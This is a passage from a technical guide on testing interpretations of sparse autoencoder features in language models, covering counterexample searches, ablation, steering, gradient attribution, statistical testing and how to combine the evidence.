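The size of the effect deserves some caution. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, inserting the tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, about the same as the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. Placing the tokens at the start worked best for about 70 per cent of features in this configuration, and activations near the start of a text can be abnormal. Inserting three unrelated tokens in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from position.

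For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It read a feature's strongest examples, proposed what the feature might be detecting, and wrote two kinds of test text. Text that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase of a reasoning example counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search stopped when it had found three of each, or after ten rounds.

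Of the 248 features from the main configurations tested in this way, the language model classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature fired on advice to tourists who "first need to traverse the dense jungle path" to reach a temple. Another fired on first-person text with words such as "first" and "effectively", including an account of stocking a break room with coffee. It also fired on a worked solution about a girl who gives away four of her seven stickers, but not on a paraphrase that solved the same problem without the first person.

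Comparisons between good and bad reasoning can be confounded in the same way. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. Some features separated the two groups well. But 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were much longer. A classifier that used only a solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was complete ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

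Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. This is plausible, but the 70 per cent figure varied by about 20 points in cross-validation. A classifier based on words scored 84 per cent, and still scored 83 per cent without the words that mark answers and structure, so completeness can't be the only difference. A stratified comparison of complete, boxed solutions of similar length would be a more direct test.

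### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They represent the model's activity on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a cue that is always present, and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The vector g stands for the many ways to word and arrange the same argument. They assume an ideal autoencoder with one feature for each direction and a penalty λ on activation. The penalty reduces the size of every activation by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large number and survives. The rest consists of many small numbers, most of which disappear.

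Suppose a and b are both 1, so the two parts are equally strong on average, and λ is 0.4. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64 per cent of its squared size. The other part keeps about 50 per cent of its squared size if it is spread over 4 directions, but only about 1 per cent if spread over 100. According to the theorem, for a fixed penalty and strength, what survives of this part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for TopK autoencoders, which keep too few activations to include so many small ones.

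The argument assumes that g averages to zero, which makes the cue the only direction that all pieces of reasoning share. If they also shared a direction for the reasoning itself, the autoencoder could preserve it as easily as the cue. The theorem shows how an autoencoder could preserve a cue and lose a varied behaviour, but whether reasoning inside a language model is that varied is an empirical question.

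### What a defender of reasoning features can reply

The criteria are strict because a feature fails if a language model can find a few texts that break the pattern within ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round. Many useful labels would probably fail, since even an "apologies" feature with 95 per cent precision sometimes fires where there is no apology. Running the same search on a well-supported feature, such as the coffee feature that fires on "espresso" in several languages, would show whether any feature can pass.

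Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One "non-reasoning" text explains how to pack fragile china by wrapping the plates separately and cushioning the cups, but planning like this is arguably a form of reasoning. The paraphrase of the sticker problem summarises the calculation, whereas the original worked through it step by step, so a feature for deliberation in progress might correctly not fire on the paraphrase. The same language model also produced both the counterexamples and the final verdict.

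A defender could also object to how the candidates were chosen. Ranking features by their highest activation in 64 tokens favours those that respond sharply to one word, while a feature for reasoning might be moderately active over a long passage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this objection in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained autoencoders on the average activity over spans of 32 to 512 tokens and looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle).

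For each kind of reasoning, the researchers chose one feature and a firing threshold, then tested the feature on 100 new passages and two rewritten versions of each. One version kept the reasoning but removed its usual cue words, and the other kept cue words but removed the reasoning. A feature from an autoencoder trained on averages detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages without cue words. Features from two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5 per cent.

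The comparison was slightly uneven because the rewrites specifically removed or kept words that activated the token-based features. The better feature still missed a third of the passages, and nobody has reported testing it with a search for counterexamples like that of Ma and colleagues. But the result suggests that some of the failures come from training on single tokens rather than from sparse autoencoders in general.

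Ma and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say their results do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. They also amplified three of the candidates, which did not improve the model's benchmark scores, but they do not regard that as a reliable test of what a feature represents. The defence is strongest as an argument that a model may represent reasoning somewhere, but it gives little support for labelling a feature "reasoning" when the feature fires on directions to a temple and not on a paraphrased sum. "First-person planning phrases" would describe several of these features better, even if they also respond to some aspect of reasoning.

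### Using close negatives to find labels that are too broad

A label can also fail because it names a whole category when the feature responds to one member. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was automatically labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label is true of every firing example, but the feature did not fire on texts written to fit the label. Labelling another feature as web development instructions failed in the same way, because that feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart.

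Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for such failures using near misses they call close negatives. For the "Hates" feature, a good close negative would be a film title with "Loves" in the same place, because the label wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on it. The principle is the same as in a minimal pair, except that the researcher searches for similar sentences instead of writing them, so the sentences may differ in more than one way.

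The three researchers found that this test exposes biases in existing methods of interpretation. They also divided explanations into separate components, which suits a feature that responds to several unrelated things, and changed the revision process to use a branching search over several rounds. This should help with overly broad labels, since a researcher can narrow one component without discarding the others. However, close negatives can't show that a label is too narrow. For that, the researcher needs examples that have the property but lack the familiar wording, such as the backtracking passages without "wait".

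## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

Close negatives and minimal pairs can narrow a label until it fits the inputs that activate a feature, but they don't show what happens after the feature fires. A feature that responds to apologies might make the model apologise, make it change the subject, or have no effect. A researcher can test this by changing the feature and observing the output, or use the model's weights to predict what a change would do.

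### Four methods and the claims they support

As before, x is the activity of a layer, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Let F(x) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the word "sorry".

Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution:

x → x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

A variant sets the feature's activation to a reference value r, such as its average, by adding (r − fᵢ(x))dᵢ. Zero suits a sparse feature because its activation is usually zero. A dense feature's activation is rarely zero, so its average is a less artificial choice.

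Steering adds the direction, scaled to length 1, with a strength c that the researcher chooses:

x → x + c·dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

Some researchers instead clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed value on every token. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first compute the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and add it back after the edit. This precaution applies to ablation too, because replacing x with an edited reconstruction also removes the unreconstructed part, and that loss alone may change the output.

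Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, gives each token t in the model's vocabulary a score:

score(t) = uₜ · norm(dᵢ)

Here uₜ is the vector the model uses to calculate how likely t is to come next, and "norm" is the rescaling step just before that calculation. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if its direction went straight to the output. Later layers process the direction first, so the projection is a prediction that still needs testing.

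Gradient attribution predicts the effect of a small edit Δ(x):

α = average over prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

The gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F changes with each entry of x. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for a prompt, using the same computation as training. The researcher can then use multiplication to predict the effect of ablating any feature, without running the model again.

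In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the log-probability of "sorry" is (0.5, −0.1). The dot product of the direction and the gradient is 0.22, so ablating the feature should change the log-probability by −2 × 0.22 = −0.44, which multiplies the probability of "sorry" by 0.64. Steering with a strength of 5 should change the log-probability by 1.1, which triples the probability. At a strength of 50, the same calculation multiplies the probability by about 60,000, which is impossible if it starts at 1 per cent. The calculation fails because it uses the slope at the model's current activity, and the slope changes as the edit grows.

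| Method | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Ablation | The model relies on the feature for this output, on these inputs |
| Steering | The direction can produce this effect, at this strength |
| Vocabulary projection | The feature would promote these tokens if later layers did not interfere |
| Gradient attribution | A small edit of this kind would change the output by about this much |

### Why activation statistics do not determine the effect

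Many researchers choose which features to steer or ablate by how strongly each feature's activations correlate with a behaviour. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that such statistics do not in general determine what steering or ablating a feature will do.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a researcher has two prompts with activities (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the log-probability of the answer is −2 for the first and −1 for the second. The function F(x) = −2.5 + 0.5x₁ + t·x₂ fits both observations for any number t, because x₂ is zero in both prompts. Steering one unit along (0, 1) changes the output by t, so the observations don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

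The general proof does the same in many dimensions. It adds ζ · (x − x₁) to the output function, where x₁ is one of the observed activities and ζ is any direction perpendicular to all the differences between observed activities. This term is zero on every observed input, so every correlation, rank test and regression stays the same. But the effect of an intervention whose average edit is ū changes by ū · ζ, which can take any value if ū lies even partly outside the span of the observed differences.

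That condition limits when the result applies. In the experiments, each group had at most eleven comparable prompts, so their differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and almost all of the typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Adding prompts that vary in the same directions would not help much, but a large and varied corpus would leave fewer directions unexplored. The proof also allows the output function to be any smooth function of moderate growth, and someone who knew more about the network could rule some of these out. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly.

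### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues also worked out why a prediction from activations differs from the actual first-order effect. They fitted a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activity, and used its slope to predict the change ρ that an intervention should cause. The difference between ρ and the attribution α is exactly

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual, s, arises because the probe fits one line across all prompts, whereas the attribution averages the slope at each prompt. Suppose the output is low and flat around one group of prompts and high and flat around another. The line between the groups rises, but a small edit to any prompt does nothing.
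- The omitted-variable term, c, arises because the probe credits a feature with the effects of whatever varies along with it. If two entries of x are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts a full effect, and editing the first alone has none.
- The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when an intervention makes its largest edits where the model is most sensitive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one prompt in four, and the output has a slope of 1 along its direction there and 0 elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 0.5 on average, but multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives only 0.125. For steering this term is zero, because the edit is the same on every prompt.

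The study measured the gap in four language models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or completing an addition. For features selected by a statistical ranking, the attribution was typically 3 to 5 per cent of the probe's slope. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

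The probe scored below chance, which suggests the comparison needs care. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation edited every token but the first. For about a third of the selected features in three of the models, the probe predicted no change or almost none, nearly always because the feature never fired on the last token. The scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases. The gap is therefore real but smaller than the headline figures imply.

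On the prompt about Turkey, gradients correctly predicted that ablating the top-ranked feature would barely change the probability of "Turkish" and that ablating the 23rd would raise it. The predicted changes were 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations of the log-probability, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The top-ranked feature had the smaller effect even though the edit to it was four times as large. Removing the 23rd feature makes "Turkish" more likely, so the feature must normally lower the probability of that answer on this prompt, and a label saying it produces the answer would have the sign of its effect wrong.

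Gradients become less reliable at predicting the effect of steering as the steering gets stronger. When the researchers steered a selected feature by an amount equal to its maximum activation, the response differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted size for 4 to 24 per cent of features, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65 to 74 per cent. Demonstrations such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature use even greater strengths, at which gradients are of little use. The effect of changing several features together can also differ from the sum of their predicted effects. On a prompt about Italy, ablating ten features together should have raised the standardised log-probability of "Italian" by 0.176 according to the sum of their gradients, but lowered it by 0.142. Combined effects therefore need to be tested directly.

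### Input scores and output scores

Vocabulary projection makes it possible to compare what a feature responds to with what it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start from the 20 tokens with the highest projection scores. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

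P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show how much input and output scores can differ. One, in layer 8, fires on "primary", and its projection also consists of forms of "primary", so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, projects to forms of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

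Few of the 6,800 randomly chosen features from two Gemma models had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both. Even when both scores are high, a feature's effect on the output may not match the input that activates it. For example, a feature that fires on "contact" made the model write about lenses.

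Filtering features by output score improves steering, though by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, fluency and obedience to the instruction. The reported gain compares their filtered features with scores that the benchmark's creators had published. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (86 per cent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21 per cent). Text produced by simply asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

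A low output score is weaker evidence than a high one. The score measures the immediate rise in the probability of 20 particular tokens, so a feature that affects tone, planning or the next paragraph could score zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried a criterion that does not depend on particular tokens in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing features this way gave steering scores 52.5 per cent higher on average than choosing by output score.

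The same study trained 90 autoencoders to test whether the ones with more interpretable features also steer better. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder steers better about 65 per cent of the time. Among features chosen for their effect on confidence, the correlation was about zero. An interpretability score, which measures how well a description predicts when a feature fires, is therefore a poor guide to the feature's effect on the model's output.

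Jørgensen and Hansen had more success by combining the two kinds of evidence. They labelled features by matching their activations to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On AxBench, their method came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, but scored below prompting. They suggest that successful steering confirms what one might consider a feature's true label. It does support the claim about the feature's effect, but a feature that produces text about baseball can still miss most posts tagged "baseball", and steering would not reveal this.

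### Features that act on attention

Some features have a clear function inside the model, but no set of tokens describes it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use only the weights to look for both these features and those that tokens can describe. They project each decoder direction onto the output vocabulary, and each encoder direction onto the vectors the model uses to represent incoming tokens. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens resemble each other in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens.

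By this criterion, about a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied are semantic on the output side. The exact share means little because they set each threshold at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features pass on the output side, while more than half do in the last layer, and the pattern is reversed on the input side. A researcher who projected only decoder directions would wrongly conclude that this model's early features are unrelated to particular tokens.

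To check these predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer on the text that activated each one most. They paired each with a feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length but no coherent tokens. The median change in the associated token's score was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the paired features.

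Liu and Deng then examined how features affect attention, which lets one token take in information from others. Each attention head compares a query from one token with keys from the others, and a feature can alter either. They projected decoder directions onto the next layer's queries and keys, then picked out features that should concentrate a token's attention on very few targets or attract attention from many tokens. Ablating a feature of the first kind typically changed the attention pattern in the predicted head at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched partner did. For the second kind, the ratio was at least 9. A label such as "directs attention to few targets" would be awkward but accurate, and someone who examined only tokens would have left the feature unnamed or invented a subject for it.

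Neither projection covers everything. For example, a list of top tokens cannot show the role of the dense nullspace features, because some of them act through the final rescaling step. Ablation can't check the encoder side of Liu and Deng's account, because it tests what a feature adds to the model's activity, not what makes the feature fire.

### The steering grid

A common way to check a label is to steer the feature at one strength and see whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, recommend a grid of experiments that varies both the strength, positive and negative, and the steering target, which can be the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction of matched size.

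Their main example is a feature of the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B. It activates most strongly on statements by the model that it has no personal thoughts or emotions, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then gave the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each of five steering strengths.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
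|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Steering the feature in either direction lowered the rate of disclaimers. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding more of it should have kept the rate high. At +500 the model often took on the voice of a philosopher, "deep in contemplation and introspection", and at +1,000 it kept repeating such phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the situation in which the feature usually fires, not the effect of its direction.

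The detector in the table checks for repeated words, repeated characters and very short answers, and it flagged nothing at +500. Yet the vocabulary of these answers was less than half as varied as that of unsteered ones. Only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, compared with 89 at strength 0. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word phrase and keeps a reasonable share of distinct words. So the philosopher's voice appears mostly in damaged text. Steering at 500 also adds a vector nearly a third as long as the average activity vector at every token, so it may not show what the feature does at its natural strength.

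A feature of Gemma 2 2B with a similar label provides cleaner evidence. Subtracting its direction at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The variety of vocabulary hardly changed, and 88.9 per cent of the answers were intact. The label gave no reason to expect the shift to "we". Most answers still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice accompanied the disclaimer more often than it replaced it.

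A weaker effect at high strength is not enough to show that a feature has a second effect. Another Qwen feature, for metaphysical questions, also seemed to lose its effect at +1,000, but 88.9 per cent of those outputs were word loops or nonsense. It is also unclear how common genuine switches are. An automatic search through 50 Qwen features found one candidate, which the researchers rejected on inspection. However, the search could not detect even the disclaimer case, and most of the strengths that changed the model's style had already damaged its text.

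### Steering several features together

The researchers also tested the disclaimer feature together with two others, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of the three at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers subtracted all three, some recipes kept their layout but contained meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+", in place of normal text.

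Subtracting three directions makes a larger edit than subtracting one at the same strength, so a fair comparison has to match the size of the edits. The cosines between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so their sum has length √(3 + 2 × 0.33) ≈ 1.91. Subtracting all three with a strength of 500 is therefore about as large an edit as subtracting one with a strength of 955. The table compares edits of roughly this size.

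| Directions subtracted | Outputs with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, one at a time | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |

The contrast with random directions is clear, even on the recipe prompt alone (4 of 12 outputs against 2 of 400), so size alone doesn't explain the codes. The contrast with the single feature is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting one feature at matched size did about as much damage as subtracting three.

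The unrelated features produced no codes, but between 8 and 54 per cent of their outputs were broken in other ways, compared with 4 per cent for the original three. Real features can evidently do much more damage than random directions of the same size, so a researcher who compares a feature only with random directions may mistake general damage for an effect specific to that feature. Other features with similar activity are a stricter control.

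Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the three features as jointly necessary for writing grounded text, but their experiment doesn't quite test that. It subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the features are inactive, so it pushes their contribution well below zero. Ablating all three would test necessity directly.

### Testing many features for necessity

Ablating thousands of features raises the same problem as running thousands of enrichment tests, since some will seem important by chance. Enkhbayar makes this point about interventions in general. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) addresses the problem by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to each layer of Gemma 2 2B. It compared the effect of ablating features tied to a single token with that of ablating random controls matched for size. The difference was significant in all 26 layers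 for one family of autoencoders and in 24 of 25 for another. A significant difference between the groups does not show that every single-token feature is necessary.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) describes a test for individual features that the researcher can stop at any time. With an ordinary test, someone who checks the p-value after every prompt and stops once it falls below 0.05 will get far more than 5 per cent false positives. Khera's method avoids this by using e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet against the hypothesis that the feature is unnecessary.

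In a simplified, invented version, the researcher starts with a stake of 1. On each prompt, they ablate the feature and a control separately and compare how much each ablation harms the correct answer. The stake grows by half if ablating the feature does more harm and shrinks by half if ablating the control does. If both are equally likely to do more harm, the expected stake stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If ablating the feature does more harm on each of the first eight prompts, the stake reaches 1.5⁸ ≈ 26, which is above 20, so the researcher may stop there.

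To test m features with a false discovery rate of q, the e-BH rule sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), and accepts the top k features. With 89 features and q = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,780, while six discoveries need e-values of at least 297 each. The proof for this rule holds however the features depend on each other, unlike the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. This is useful because features in an autoencoder are usually correlated.

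Khera applied the method to GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Six of 89 candidates passed, and five of these have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a Gaussian approximation, which Enkhbayar used, recovered none from the same data. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the outcome, not whether the model needs it, so this result doesn't make them the worse method.

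### What ablation alone leaves open

If ablating a feature doesn't change the output, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for its removal. For example, if two features both carry the information that a sentence is an apology, removing either one may change nothing, and only removing both would show that the model uses them. Absorption can hide a model's reliance on a feature in a similar way.

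An ablation can still refute a plausible explanation of what a feature does. Moghadasi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that fire when GPT-2 small fails at the same name-completion task. The feature most strongly associated with failure had the published label "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3 per cent of those sentences. Ablating the feature did not help, as correct answers went from three of 45 to two. The feature also ranked first in only one of five repetitions of the analysis. It probably marks the word "keys" while the failure has some other cause, although the result could also occur if other parts of the model took over the feature's role after the ablation.

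When an ablation has an effect, the next step is to test whether that effect is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a toy model with known properties and defines specificity as the drop in the targeted property divided by the average movement of all the others. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did general damage. In a language model, one can compare the increase in prediction error at tokens where the named property is present with the increase elsewhere. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this for 405 features, apparently candidates that had passed an enrichment test, and paired them with controls of similar activity. It found that strong enrichment predicts a specific effect only imperfectly.

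Even a large and specific effect doesn't show that the feature is sufficient, because the model may need other features as well. Guo and colleagues make the same point about attribution, which measures the size of an effect but doesn't show whether the feature is the only mechanism behind it.

### A short protocol with controls

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) sets its rules before the final test. It calls a feature causal only for a particular output, and only if the effect is large enough, exceeds that of matched controls, and is specific to the named property. The following steps apply the same standard to a language model.

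1. Write down the output that should change, the direction of the change and the smallest effect that would matter. For "apologies", this might be a fall in the probability of "sorry" after the user points out a mistake.
2. Choose prompts that played no part in training the autoencoder or writing the label. Include some where the property is absent.
3. Use gradient attribution at every token position to shortlist features, and vocabulary projection to see which tokens each might promote.
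4. Ablate each feature on the shortlist, keeping the part of the activity that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. Do the same with control features that fire on the same tokens and make edits of similar size. Add random directions as a weaker check.
5. Compare the effect on the chosen output with the effect on unrelated outputs, and correct for the number of features tested.
6. If nothing changes, ablate the feature together with its likely substitutes, such as features with similar directions or more specific ones that fire on the same tokens.
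7. Steer at several strengths in both directions, starting within the feature's natural range. At each strength, measure the variety of vocabulary, read some of the outputs, and record where the effect first changes character or the text begins to break down.

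## Combining the evidence into one interpretation

After these tests, a researcher may have half a dozen results for one feature, and they often disagree. The strongest firings suggest one label, an enrichment test suggests another, and steering produces text that fits neither. To combine the results, the researcher has to work out which interpretations each result rules out and which remain.

### The evidence record

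It helps to keep one page per feature. The top of the page gives the model, layer, autoencoder, corpus and firing threshold, since a result may not hold if any of these changes. Below that, each line of evidence has a row with its result, its uncertainty, the rival interpretations it excludes and those it leaves open. The table below shows what typically goes in each row.

| Evidence | Result | Main uncertainty | Excludes | Leaves open |
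|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sweep | Share of firings with the property, by strength | Passages read per band | A label that fits only the strongest firings | Whatever always accompanies the property |
| Enrichment | Lift, precision, recall | Number of independent documents | A chance association | Confounders |
| Concentration | Largest share, effective number of sources | Few firings | A quirk of one source | A quirk that many sources share |
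| Conditional effect | Change in firing rate with named properties fixed | Annotation errors | The properties held fixed | Properties nobody recorded |
| Ablation | Change in a named output, against matched controls | Variation between prompts | No influence on that output | Influence on other outputs |
| Steering | Change in output at each strength | Damage to the text | A different or broader effect | Whether the model uses the direction at natural strength |

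The last two columns matter most. If most apologies in the corpus come from customer service, a hundred more strong firings on apologies would not help decide between the two interpretations, even though they would make the sweep look more impressive.

### Why the results should not be averaged

Scoring each row and averaging the scores hides important differences, because the rows concern different claims. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 for precision, 0.9 for recall and 0 for its effect on the output, while another scores 0.6 on all three (invented numbers). Both average 0.6, although the first is an excellent detector with no effect on the output and the second is mediocre on all three measures. For this reason, Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the parts of a network, has no overall score. Under its rule, a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of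 evidence.

Two tests of the same claim can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that pick out the words behind a model's prediction. One common test keeps only those words and checks that the prediction stays the same. Another deletes them and checks that the prediction changes. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "great" and "cast" or both "sharp" and "script", and a review contains all four words. The explanation "great, cast" passes the first test but fails the second, because the other pair remains after the deletion. The explanation "great, sharp" fails the first test and passes the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three standard tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of test, or of weights in an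 average, partly determines which explanation ranks higher. They argue that this choice should be justified by what the explanation is for.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for each claim separately. Selected examples of a feature firing are weak evidence for a description of it. Correct predictions on unseen texts are moderate evidence, and near misses that separate the feature from similar ones are stronger evidence. For a claim about mechanism, an intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence.

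Combining the evidence helps when writing the interpretation, provided that tests of the feature's input and output stay separate. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on firing examples did better on tests of the input, while descriptions based on promoted tokens did better on tests of the output. Descriptions that used both kinds did better on both tests. *FADE* (2025) similarly reports that descriptions based on vocabulary projection did worse on three scores that measure activation and better on one that measures effect.

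*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combines the evidence in one step. A language model receives ten passages with their activations, the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, the ten that it suppresses most, and the feature's layer. It returns a short explanation with high, medium or low confidence. This is quick, but a single rating of "medium" doesn't show whether the doubt is about what activates the feature or about how the feature affects the output.

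### Why results from the same texts are not independent

Agreement between tests is convincing only if the tests could have gone wrong in different ways. Epidemiologists look for this kind of agreement through triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as comparing approaches whose main biases are largely unrelated and ideally push the result in opposite directions. Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not qualify, because the same unmeasured confounders affect all of them and the answer they agree on is probably confounded.

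Tests on one corpus share its confounders. If every mention of inflation comes with a percentage sign, a sweep, an enrichment test and a regression will all fail to show whether a feature responds to inflation or to the sign. The worst case is testing a label on the examples that suggested it, which Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse features rightly calls circular.

Counting related results separately exaggerates their statistical significance. Fisher's method combines k p-values by calculating −2 Σ ln pᵢ and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three independent results with p = 0.04 give 19.3, for a combined p-value of 0.004. If the three tests are really one test in different forms, the correct value is still 0.04. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* uses Brown's method, which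 rescales the distribution to allow for correlation between p-values, because its analyses shared the same healthy tissue samples. This corrects for the double counting but does not identify a confound that the tests share.

More independent evidence can come from minimal pairs, texts from another source, or interventions on new prompts. Liu and Deng's projections use only weights, so they don't depend on which texts the researcher chose for the sweep. But all of these depend on the same autoencoder.

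Splitting the data addresses the narrower problem of labels that fit one set by chance, since such a label would probably fail on the next set. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* divides a million simulated particle events into five sets: 75 per cent for training the autoencoder, 10 per cent for checking its reconstruction, 7 per cent for finding candidate features, 6 per cent for testing them and 2 per cent for interventions. However, all five sets would share any flaw in the simulation.

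### Common patterns and what to conclude

| Pattern | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All lines agree, on different texts | Accept the interpretation for the inputs and outputs tested | Try a new kind of text |
| Enrichment vanishes when another property is held fixed | Prefer the property held fixed | Test it with minimal pairs |
| Strong firings are clean, weak ones mixed | State a threshold, or broaden the interpretation if the weak cases are related | Read more weak firings |
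| Input and output differ | Record both, and infer neither from the other | Look for a connection |
| Activity comes from one source | Make no general claim yet | Look for the property elsewhere |
| Input evidence is good, but ablation does nothing | Keep the input claim, and make no claim about reliance | Ablate likely substitutes, and measure other outputs |

If a feature's enrichment for a property disappears when the researcher controls for another variable, this counts against the property as an interpretation only if that variable was an appropriate one to control for. For example, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, so controlling for hippocampus size could hide a feature's real response to the disease.

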